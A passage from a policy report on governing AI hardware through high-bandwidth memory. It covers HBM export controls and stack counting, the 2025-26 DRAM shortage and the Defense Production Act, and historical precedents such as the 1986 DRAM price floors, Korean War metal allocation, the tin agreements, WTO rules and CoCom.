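A careful regulator can allow for these errors. Unrecorded memory stacks are a worse problem, because they make the calculated limit too low by an unknown amount. The register would therefore need the cooperation of every manufacturer, including CXMT.

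Even a perfect count of HBM purchases would not show who ends up with the chips, because chip designers such as Nvidia and Google buy the HBM and AI developers rarely do. A regulator could therefore use HBM records to check a cap on world production of AI chips, or on what one country's designers can build. It would still need a register of the chips to find out how much computing power OpenAI or DeepSeek has.

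A small version of stack-counting already exists in American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets exporters send certain older stacks to China without a licence if they will be used in chips too weak to fall under AI chip controls. The chip designer must buy the stacks directly, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging plant. Unless a company from the United States or certain friendly countries runs the plant, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them.

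If the number returned differs from the number sent by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the difference before releasing the chips to the designer. The exporter has 60 days to report a discrepancy that remains unexplained. For an order of 100,000 stacks, 1% is 1,000 stacks, enough for 125 chips with eight stacks each. That loss is small compared with national stocks of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it would matter a good deal under the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

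### Why the same calculation fails for ordinary RAM

The world bought almost $200 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, at an average price of $1.90 per gigabit, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). That implies about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 billion gigabytes, of which HBM is a small part. A standard server with eight H100s has about 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary RAM, so the quarter's output could supply 6.5 million such servers, containing 52 million H100s. This upper limit is too high to rule anything out, since it is more than twice the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

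A regulator could try to subtract the RAM that went into other products, but the estimate would have to be extremely accurate. A 1% error in the quarter's total is 130 million gigabytes, enough RAM for the servers that house about 520,000 H100s.

Companies can also choose how much RAM to use per AI chip. The H100 server has 250 gigabytes for each AI chip. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks have 1.5 terabytes for each general-purpose processor, according to Counterpoint Research figures relayed by ITHome. Each of these processors is paired with two AI chips, which gives 750 gigabytes per AI chip. A company facing a limit on RAM could go back to using less, with some loss of performance.

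Much of the RAM is also interchangeable. Server modules have components that PC modules lack, but the memory dies are largely the same. At 16 gigabytes per PC, the RAM for 1,250 PCs would equip ten servers with a total of 80 H100s. Distributors and second-hand dealers trade these modules worldwide, and a buyer who split an order among several sellers would look like any other customer.

Most RAM once went into products that had nothing to do with AI, but that is much less certain now. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres will consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. The figure includes memory for websites, company databases and other ordinary cloud computing, so AI's share is lower. But AI is also raising demand for ordinary RAM, because software agents run programs on general-purpose processors as well as on AI chips.

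If AI accounted for a larger share of RAM demand, RAM purchases would be a better sign of a company's plans, but still not a good measure of its computing power. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, roughly 40% of world output. Requiring companies to report contracts of that size would give governments early notice of the largest projects but miss smaller ones. Regulators still could not tell whether a data centre used its RAM to train a model or store email.

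Limits on RAM and HBM would also have different side effects. In June 2026, American associations of carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers and telecoms companies asked their government to address the current memory shortage. A limit on RAM sales would hurt these industries first, because AI companies can usually outbid them. A limit on HBM might help them, since memory makers have been moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM and could move some of it back.

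### The American control on HBM

Before December 2024, American rules kept the best AI chips out of China but let Chinese companies buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to build their own. Huawei bought most of its HBM from Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this route by requiring a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and about two dozen other countries, including Russia and Iran.

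The rule defines the memory by its bandwidth density, the number of gigabytes it can deliver each second divided by its area in square millimetres. Memory with a density above 2 requires a licence. The bureau chose density because designers could have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimated the bandwidth density of older generations of HBM. An HBM2E stack delivers 461 gigabytes a second from an area of perhaps 100 to 125 square millimetres, or between 3.7 and 4.6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. HBM2, from 2016, comes to about 3.1. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded 2. A DDR5 memory chip of the kind used in new PCs delivers about 6 gigabytes a second from a slightly smaller area, which is less than 0.1, so the rule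 can restrict HBM without affecting ordinary RAM.

CSIS gave the threshold as 3.3, but in the rule that is only the upper limit for the stack-counting exception. HBM2 falls between the rule's actual threshold and 3.3, so a Chinese designer of weaker chips can still buy it under the exception. Officials told CSIS they intended this.

Most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korea, where American export law does not normally apply. The United States restricts its sale to China through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The rule covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix because both use American equipment to make all their chips. The restriction also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so Huawei cannot buy the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The US Bureau of Industry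 and Security normally refuses licences for Chinese companies and grants them to foreign companies with operations in China.

The rule covers only separate stacks. Once a packaging company has joined HBM to a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply instead.

### How much difference has the control made?

Wang predicted in December 2024 that Chinese companies would feel the effect only in late 2025 or 2026, because they had stockpiles to use up. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), by Grunewald and Akula, reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during the nine months when American officials were signalling that a control was coming. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month between the announcement and the date when exporters had to comply. At eight stacks each, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs if every chip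 works, or about 1.1 million at the 70% yield that Grunewald and Akula use elsewhere in the article.

The best evidence that the HBM restrictions matter comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, by Li, Anderson and colleagues, quotes it at length. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 but only about 300,000 in 2026, when its imported memory would run out. If China could have bought enough HBM for all the logic dies it was able to make, the 2026 figure would have been over 5 million. These are forecasts, and the 5 million figure depends on optimistic assumptions about China's logic factories. Still, the difference is sixteenfold, so the forecasts could be well off and the restrictions would still have a large effect. China also reportedly asked the United States to loosen them during trade talks.

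Grunewald and Akula want tighter controls and list several gaps besides the long warning. Some buyers exploited the exemption for finished chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that the combined product could pass as a permitted export and customers in China could then remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. The incentive remains, since foreign HBM is much better than China's own.

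The controls on equipment for making HBM have gaps too. The United States exempted companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older lithography machines. Chinese factories can use these to make finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and causes more defects. The controls also left out tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes thinner stacks and will probably matter for future generations of HBM.

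CXMT itself avoided the Entity List, the American register of foreign companies that need special licences to buy American goods. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. American officials reportedly considered adding CXMT in May 2025 but seem to have shelved the idea.

Letting China buy Nvidia's H200 has since weakened the HBM rule. Each H200 brings 141 gigabytes of HBM3E into China legally, because the memory is already part of a chip. Chinese AI companies can then use better memory than Huawei can obtain for its own products. The stated purpose of the H200 sales is to keep customers from switching to Huawei, and Grunewald and Akula note that the HBM rule still serves that purpose by limiting how many chips Huawei can make.

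### South Korea's position

South Korea supplies most of the memory but did not write the rule governing its sale to China. Samsung bore most of the cost of that rule. China accounted for about 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, according to Wang, while SK Hynix and Micron sold mainly to Nvidia and other customers outside China.

In August 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that had let the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and said that it did not intend to license expansion or upgrades there. It has also awarded Samsung up to $6.4 billion to build plants in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million to build an HBM packaging plant in Indiana.

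Li and colleagues, members of a student policy programme, argue that South Korea depends on the United States for security and on China for trade, and that abrupt American decisions make it less willing to cooperate. They recommend giving Seoul more incentives and a part in designing the controls. Samsung's rush to sell before the deadline supports their point that the companies respond to commercial pressure. It also supports Grunewald and Akula's demand for less warning, but less warning would make it harder to consult Seoul.

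CSIS suggests that Seoul may be content to let Washington decide, because China has less reason to retaliate against a country that is only obeying someone else's rule. CSIS was discussing chipmaking equipment, but the point applies equally to memory. If an international body asked Seoul to license or report HBM sales under South Korean law, the government would lose that excuse but gain a formal say, which it now lacks, over the country's most valuable export.

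### Can China make its own HBM?

CXMT was mass-producing HBM2 in early 2026, ten years after South Korean companies first did so. Grunewald and Akula report that it was skipping HBM2E to develop HBM3, which they put three to four years behind the leaders' technology. In December 2024, Wang had estimated a gap of six to eight years.

Grunewald and Akula's best guess is that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. They call the units "dies", but the figures match only if they mean complete stacks. At eight stacks per chip, with 70% of the chips working, 7 million stacks would yield about 610,000 working chips. If they meant single layers, at eight layers to a stack, the total would be about 77,000 chips. They describe the estimate as highly uncertain, and on either reading it falls well short of Chinese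 demand.

Later figures show CXMT growing fast in ordinary DRAM. According to Counterpoint Research, its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before slipping to 9%. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT is pursuing a second factory in Beijing, which would bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month. Samsung makes 650,000 to 700,000 a month. Apple has reportedly lobbied the US government for permission to use CXMT's chips.

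This growth does not translate directly into HBM. A company that makes good DRAM dies still has to cut thousands of deep, narrow holes through each one, stack the dies accurately and test the result. The American rules of December 2024 also restrict machines for etching such holes to a depth of at least ten times their width. Counterpoint Research attributes CXMT's rise to demand for ordinary memory and expects its share to fall further as the Korean companies sell more HBM4.

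The equipment controls may take longer to work than the control on HBM did. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT has bought enough machines to make HBM until 2026 or 2027, and will then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. If CXMT succeeds anyway, an agreement that counted only Korean and American stacks would miss a large and growing part of the supply.

### Can designers do without HBM?

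Every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, uses HBM, but there are other ways to supply a processor with data. The oldest is to use slower memory and more processors. Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, two Chinese supercomputers installed in 2021, are among the most powerful scientific computers in the world. According to The Next Platform, they appear to use ordinary DDR4 memory and fairly old 14-nanometre chips. But scientific simulation is a different task from running a language model, and these machines do not show that the approach would be affordable for AI.

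Graphics memory, which is common in gaming PCs, is a closer substitute. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of it and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second, more than half the H100's. The American HBM rule doesn't cover these memory chips because each has a bandwidth density below 1. The card's small memory capacity and slower links to other cards make it a poor choice for training a large model, but it can run a smaller one well.

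A few American companies put the memory inside the processor. This memory, called SRAM, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per byte. Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need more than 300 of them. Cerebras makes a single chip from almost a whole wafer and fits 44 gigabytes on it. Both designs can produce text very quickly, but they need a lot of advanced logic manufacturing, which China is short of.

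A tight limit on HBM would make all these alternatives more attractive, especially for running trained models. A regulator could cover the alternatives by also limiting chips according to total processing performance, which does not depend on the type of memory.

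## When have governments rationed or priced memory chips and other scarce goods?

Governments have intervened in the memory market before to raise prices, as when the United States and Japan set price floors for DRAM in 1986. No international body has rationed memory chips, and the nearest precedents concern raw materials. An international conference shared out scarce metals and sulphur during the Korean War, and a council of governments managed the price of tin for almost thirty years. The memory shortage that began in 2025 has revived the question of rationing, though for now the memory makers decide which buyers go without.

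### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

The main cause is the building of AI data centres, which need a lot of ordinary DRAM and have also led memory makers to move production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so the switch takes more memory off the general market than it adds to the AI market.

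Supply responds slowly because a new factory takes years to build. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. SK Hynix's finance chief expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

Large consumer brands have mostly passed the cost on to customers. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and the same Xbox costs a third more than it did a year ago. Smaller manufacturers have had more trouble getting memory. One American developer of driver-assistance systems paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for a component. W5 Technologies, which makes military communications equipment, heard in late May that its servers were on the way, but days later the supplier said it had given them to a "more important order".

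Memory makers choose their customers partly on price, but they now also want contracts of up to five years, with 25–30% of the money in advance or a contribution to the cost of a new factory. Elon Musk reportedly offered Samsung a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for factories, and Samsung's chairman replied each time that everyone else was offering the same. SK Hynix has already sold its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029. A public authority would have to override contracts that buyers had already partly paid for to redirect this memory.

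### How much memory did OpenAI buy?

In October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data centre project. This was the best-known deal of the shortage, but it may not have been a purchase. OpenAI (2025) described the 900,000 wafers a month as a production target for the two companies, though news outlets treated the figure as OpenAI's order. The parties signed a letter of intent, according to DIGITIMES, and such letters do not usually oblige anyone to buy or sell.

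The deliveries reported since then are much smaller. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 in the second half of 2026. At 288 gigabits (36 gigabytes) a stack, that is about 2.8 million stacks, enough for roughly 350,000 chips with eight stacks each. The total is less than 1% of the DRAM the world bought in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's total use is higher, because the chips it rents from other companies contain memory too.

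The announcement may still have made the shortage worse. A phone maker that believed OpenAI had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early and to order more than it needed. Governments that required companies to report large memory contracts would have to separate binding orders from letters of intent, or their records would include a lot of memory that nobody had bought.

### The industries that asked for help

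On 3 June 2026 nine American trade associations warned the Treasury and Commerce secretaries of higher prices for households and risks to the production of cars and medical devices (NCTA, *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026). They mostly asked for more supply, through faster expansion of factories, fewer regulatory barriers, and quicker approval of products redesigned to use other chips. But they also asked the government to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". That could mean anything from informal persuasion to compulsory rationing, and the letter does not mention the Defense Production Act.

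SEMI, the chip industry's association, answered on 1 July with *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), which opposed "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" and asked for longer tax credits, quicker permits and tax relief for the industries that buy memory. SEMI said memory makers would spend $52 billion on factory equipment in 2026, 29% more than the year before, and projected that their output would grow by 19% a year.

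Deutscher (2026) notes in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* that SEMI's members include Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. All three profit from high prices, but the argument about investment is still serious, because a company that expects a price cap has less reason to build a factory. The argument is weaker against allocation. SEMI wrote in its letter that memory makers already use "structural allocations to critical end sectors", so its members evidently think some rationing is compatible with investment, at least when they do the rationing themselves.

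In August The New York Times reported calls for the government to go further and allocate chips under the Defense Production Act.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, three months into the Korean War. The Act let the government control wages and prices and requisition property, but those powers lapsed in 1953, as Nicastro (2024) explained in testimony to Congress. The President therefore cannot use the Act to cap the price of memory.

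The remaining provisions include Title I, on priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the government can attach a rating and a delivery date to a contract, according to a Congressional Research Service note (2026). The supplier must accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones. A contractor passes the rating down to its own suppliers, so a rating on the military contract behind W5's order could have stopped the supplier from giving the servers to someone else.

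The allocations power is broader, and governments have used it much less. Federal regulations provide for three kinds of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve some of its capacity for rated orders, a directive requires it to do or stop doing something, and an allotment limits how much of a material may go to a particular use. An allotment for memory in data centres would closely resemble the kind of control discussed in this report, though only one country would apply it.

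The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out two findings that the President must first make. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Memory probably meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the armed forces use a small share of the world's memory and ordinary priority ratings might be enough to secure it. High laptop prices alone would not justify an allocation order. However, courts tend to defer to presidents on national defence, and the Act defines defence broadly.

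Congress may narrow the power. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it in a stopgap funding bill, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) says the President signed the bill on 2 September.

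### Why the Act reaches few memory makers

The United States has one commercial memory factory, Micron's plant in Virginia, and it makes older products for cars, aircraft, defence and industry, according to Mint's *America is behind on memory chips*. A rated order does not legally bind a factory in South Korea. The Pentagon has voluntary supply arrangements with several allies, including South Korea, under which each side asks its companies to prioritise the other's orders, but only for defence.

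Micron is a partial exception because it is an American company with large plants in Asia. The Trump administration set a rough precedent in April 2020, when it invoked the Defense Production Act against the mask maker 3M. 3M then agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factories in China. It also resisted a request to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America, warning that other countries would retaliate. If Washington redirected Micron's Taiwanese or Japanese output in the same way, it would also risk retaliation.

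The American government has far more power over the buyers of memory than over foreign makers such as Samsung. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are all American. If the government limited how much memory these companies could install in American data centres, it would leave more for other buyers without having to give Samsung any orders. The companies could respond by building more data centres abroad, which is one reason to want an international rule.

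### What the government has done

The Trump administration has focused on getting memory makers to build in the United States. A 25% tariff on some chips took effect in January 2026, with exemptions for chips used in data centres and consumer electronics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later warned that Korean and Taiwanese companies that did not invest in the United States could face tariffs of up to 100%, according to The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026).

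This policy does little for anyone who needs memory now. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will begin to increase production in mid-2027, and SK Hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana won't start mass production until 2029. A wider tariff would raise prices in the meantime. Troy Stangarone of the Korea Economic Institute of America told Mint that such a tariff would be "self-defeating".

The Korean companies can also bargain. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, reportedly wants permission to send more American equipment to a factory in Dalian, China, before it builds a factory in the United States. The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*, a Reuters report, says both factories would make flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In a shortage, a government that wants more memory may have to loosen export controls it uses for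 other purposes.

The administration has been more willing to use the Defense Production Act for weapons. In June 2026 President Trump invoked a section that lets companies make voluntary agreements to help national defence, aiming to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Memory makers and their customers could in principle make similar agreements under government supervision.

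Even the threat of invoking the Act can be useful. During the 2021 chip shortage, many companies refused to tell the Commerce Department how they divided their supply among customers. The department then sent a voluntary questionnaire with a 45-day deadline, and Fortune (2021) reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, had warned that she might invoke the Act if they did not answer. Samsung and SK Hynix replied but withheld confidential customer details, which are what an international register of memory sales would need most.

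### Price floors for DRAM, 1986–1991

In the early 1980s, Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba took most of the world DRAM market from American companies. Prices collapsed in 1985. Intel, which had made the first commercially successful DRAM chip, left the DRAM business, and so did most of its American competitors. The remaining American companies accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which means selling exports for less than they cost to make or less than their price at home.

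The two governments settled the dispute with a five-year agreement in 1986. The US Commerce Department suspended its dumping cases, and in return each Japanese company promised not to sell DRAM in the United States below a floor price. The department collected cost data from each company and recalculated that company's floor every quarter. The floor was the cost of making the chip plus overheads, with an 8% profit added to the total. Efficient companies had lower floors, which allowed some price competition.

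A price floor in the United States alone would have diverted cheap chips to other countries. American computer makers could have moved assembly to Singapore, for example, and bought DRAM there for less. Japan therefore agreed to prevent dumping in other countries too. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) collected data on costs and export prices, required export licences for even small shipments, and published demand forecasts to guide production. In early 1987 it asked companies to cut output. Such requests had no legal force, but companies that depended on MITI's goodwill usually complied.

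In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools, because his administration judged that Japan was not complying fully with its chip agreement with the United States. The administration cited continued dumping in other countries and the failure of foreign chipmakers to sell more in Japan. Reagan lifted the tariffs related to dumping later that year, after prices rose.

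By 1988 DRAM was scarce, and market prices were well above the price floors. Economists disagree about how much the agreement was to blame. Demand had recovered strongly and manufacturers had trouble with the new one-megabit chips, but MITI's production cuts had come just before the shortage. American computer makers paid the higher prices, and the Japanese companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain made large profits.

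Few American companies returned to the market. Seven of them, including IBM and Intel, planned a joint DRAM manufacturer called US Memories in 1989, but abandoned it in January 1990 after prices fell and other computer makers declined to invest. The price floors helped Micron survive, but Samsung probably gained the most. It had begun making DRAM in 1983 and had lost heavily on it. No price floor applied to its chips, so it could undercut Japanese companies while charging the high prices of 1988. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. China's CXMT is in a similar position today, because a limit on Korean and American memory would raise the price of its chips without restricting how many it could sell.

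The agreement also caused trouble with countries that had not signed it. European buyers objected to paying more for chips because of a deal between the United States and Japan, and the European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Japan replied that MITI had only given advice. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan, holding that the advice counted as an export restriction because companies had enough incentive to follow it and the system depended essentially on government action. The panel found too little evidence for another of the Community's complaints, that Japan was favouring American chips in its home market.

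By 1990, American computer makers had turned against the price floors, and that year they and the chipmakers jointly asked for a successor agreement without price floors. The floors ended in 1991. The new agreement only required Japanese companies to keep cost data ready in case of a dumping complaint.

The agreement is good evidence that governments can monitor DRAM prices, company by company, when a few producers dominate the market. This monitoring took two governments with detailed cost data, one of which could threaten the other with tariffs. The agreement is not evidence that price floors would slow AI, because the richest buyers could pay the higher prices and memory makers might use the extra money to build more factories.

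### Sharing out metals during the Korean War

The International Materials Conference came much closer to rationing. When the Korean War began in 1950, governments and manufacturers rushed to stockpile raw materials, and prices rose sharply. The United States, Britain and France set up the conference in Washington early in 1951, and more than two dozen non-communist countries eventually took part. The main producing and consuming countries sat together on its seven committees, each of which covered one material or a group of materials.

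Each committee asked governments how much they produced and needed, then compared total needs with the expected supply. If supply fell short, the committee recommended a share for each country for the next three months. Defence needs normally came first, and the committee divided the rest largely according to past consumption. For example, if producers could supply 100,000 tonnes of a metal and defence needed 10,000, 90,000 would remain for civilian industries. If those industries had used 120,000 tonnes in the year chosen for comparison, civilian users in every country would get 75% of their earlier consumption. The committees allocated copper, zinc, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and sulphur. They discussed cotton and wool but did not allocate them.

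The conference could not enforce its recommendations, and governments that accepted them carried them out under their own laws. Exporting countries licensed shipments, and importing countries limited what their industries could buy. The United States used controls under the new Defense Production Act. Some members of Congress objected that an international committee was deciding how much metal American factories could have.

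Sulphur is the most useful comparison for HBM. The United States mined most of the world's elemental sulphur, and British industry needed it to make sulphuric acid. American officials could have kept more of it at home, but they needed other countries' metals and wanted their allies to rearm. South Korea is in a similar position with HBM because its memory makers depend on American and Dutch companies for chipmaking machines. An allocation scheme limited to HBM would require major concessions from South Korea, which guaranteed supplies of machines or finished AI chips could help offset.

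As shortages eased during 1952, the committees ended their allocations one by one, and the conference closed in 1953. Everyone had wanted more copper and sulphur, and governments accepted rationing because they expected it to be brief. Safety limits on AI hardware would have to continue even when factories had chips to spare, which is when producers would most want to sell them. Dividing AI hardware by past consumption would also be contentious, because it would lock in the American lead and leave very little for countries that are only now building data centres.

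### The tin agreements

The International Tin Agreements lasted much longer, with the first taking effect in 1956 and the sixth in 1982. Under these treaties, producing countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand sat with consuming countries on an International Tin Council in London. Each side had the same number of votes, and important decisions needed a majority on both sides. The council set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin.

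A manager kept the price of tin between a floor and a ceiling by buying tin for a buffer stock when the price neared the floor and selling from the stock when it neared the ceiling. If buying wasn't enough, the council could order export quotas, which producing governments had to enforce.

The ceiling was the weaker limit, because the manager could defend it only while he had tin to sell. He ran out in 1977 and in other years, and the price rose above it. The floor held for longer, but it encouraged production outside the agreement and encouraged users to switch to other materials. Brazil, which was not a member, greatly increased its output in the 1980s, and drinks companies replaced tinplate cans with aluminium ones. The United States, a major consumer, left after the fifth agreement. Members cut their exports from 1982, but smugglers evaded the quotas, moving much of their tin through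 Singapore.

The manager kept buying, increasingly with borrowed money and contracts for future delivery. On 24 October 1985 he announced that he could not pay. The London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading, and the price fell by about half when dealers resumed trading elsewhere. The council owed banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and its members refused to cover the losses. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors could not make the member states pay. The members settled the following year for £182.5 million, a fraction of the debt.

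A buffer stock would work worse for memory than for tin. Tin keeps indefinitely, but a stack of HBM3 loses much of its value when HBM4 arrives, and a designer can't simply put it into a chip built for another generation. The export quotas are a better guide to how a hardware agreement might fare. They held only while members controlled most of the supply, and the high prices they caused led non-members to produce more. China's CXMT is already growing fast without such an agreement, so leaving China out of one would be a serious mistake.

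### What trade law allows

Nearly all the governments that matter here belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT in 1995. Taiwan is a member as a separate customs territory. Article XI of the GATT forbids members to limit the quantity of imports or exports through quotas, licences or other measures. The ban does not cover tariffs or other taxes, so it does not apply to the American tariff on chips, though that tariff may break other trade rules. It would apply directly to a fixed quota on HBM exports.

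China's experience shows how strict the article can be. It limited exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, arguing that this conserved scarce resources. The WTO ruled against it in 2014, partly because Chinese users did not face equivalent limits, and China dropped the quotas the next year.

One exception lets a country restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of something essential to it. Another, in Article XX, covers products in short supply generally, provided every member remains entitled to a fair share of the world's supply. A revived materials conference could probably use the Article XX exception to share out memory in the current crisis. But a government that relies on it must end its measures once the shortage is over, so the exception would not support a lasting safety limit.

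Such a limit would have to rely on the national security exception in Article XXI, which lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or "other emergency in international relations". The American government maintains that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on goods passing through its territory from Ukraine, but only after checking that an emergency existed. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. It is hard to say how a panel would treat the danger of an AI system that nobody had yet built.

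An international agreement could avoid some of these problems. Article XI concerns trade, so a cap on how many AI chips a country makes would probably be lawful if it applied equally to chips for domestic and foreign buyers. A ban on selling chips to non-members, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would be much more open to a complaint, as MITI's export monitoring was. Members could ask the WTO for a waiver, which formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members. They could also seek a UN Security Council resolution, since Article XXI exempts action that the UN Charter requires for international peace and security.

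A country that lost a WTO case might not have to change much in practice. The WTO's appeals court has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

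## How were powerful computers controlled during and after the Cold War?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies decided together which computers communist countries could buy. In the 1980s the United States and Japan, the only countries that made supercomputers, also set conditions on how buyers elsewhere used them. These controls weakened when cheap processors became fast enough to do the same work as the controlled machines, and when the allies no longer had a common enemy.

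### One objection could stop a sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1988 its 16 members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty, and its members kept its work secret. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, attributes CoCom's early unity to American aid, which until 1955 exceeded Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe.

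CoCom kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear goods, and one of industrial goods with military uses, including computers. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland, for instance, applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. Every member had to consent to the sale.

CoCom's members usually approved requests to export controlled goods. They considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Computers made up 63% of the value of the exports they approved that year. The bigger complaint was delay, because several American departments reviewed each request and often missed CoCom's deadlines.

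CoCom could not punish anyone. Member governments enforced its decisions under their own laws, and about a dozen times in thirty years a member invoked its national interest and went ahead with a sale anyway. The United States achieved less when it refused sales outside CoCom. In 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and a French company eventually got the contract.

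According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), CoCom's effect became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. In 1991 a joint American and Russian study found that Russian manufacturers had not yet matched Intel's 386, a processor from 1985. Central planning probably also contributed to the lag, and nobody has separated its effect from that of CoCom's controls.

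### The agreement with Japan

CoCom controlled sales to communist countries, but a Soviet scientist could still use a supercomputer outside the communist bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to require every foreign buyer of a supercomputer to deny access to nationals of the countries under CoCom's embargo. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, counts 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's. Sixty-five of them were in the United States.

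The United States had no such rule at home. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas to enforce the agreement, while scientists from embargoed countries had used American machines for hundreds of hours. American officials worried that universities would see a ban as an attack on academic freedom. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for four new university centres, said there were too many remote terminals to secure.

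According to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998), the arrangement worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. Manufacturers made few supercomputers, and the machines were too big to smuggle easily. They also needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer who got one secretly would have had trouble running it. Even then, American companies complained that Japan enforced the rules less strictly and let Japanese companies sell where American companies could not.

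### A Cray for India

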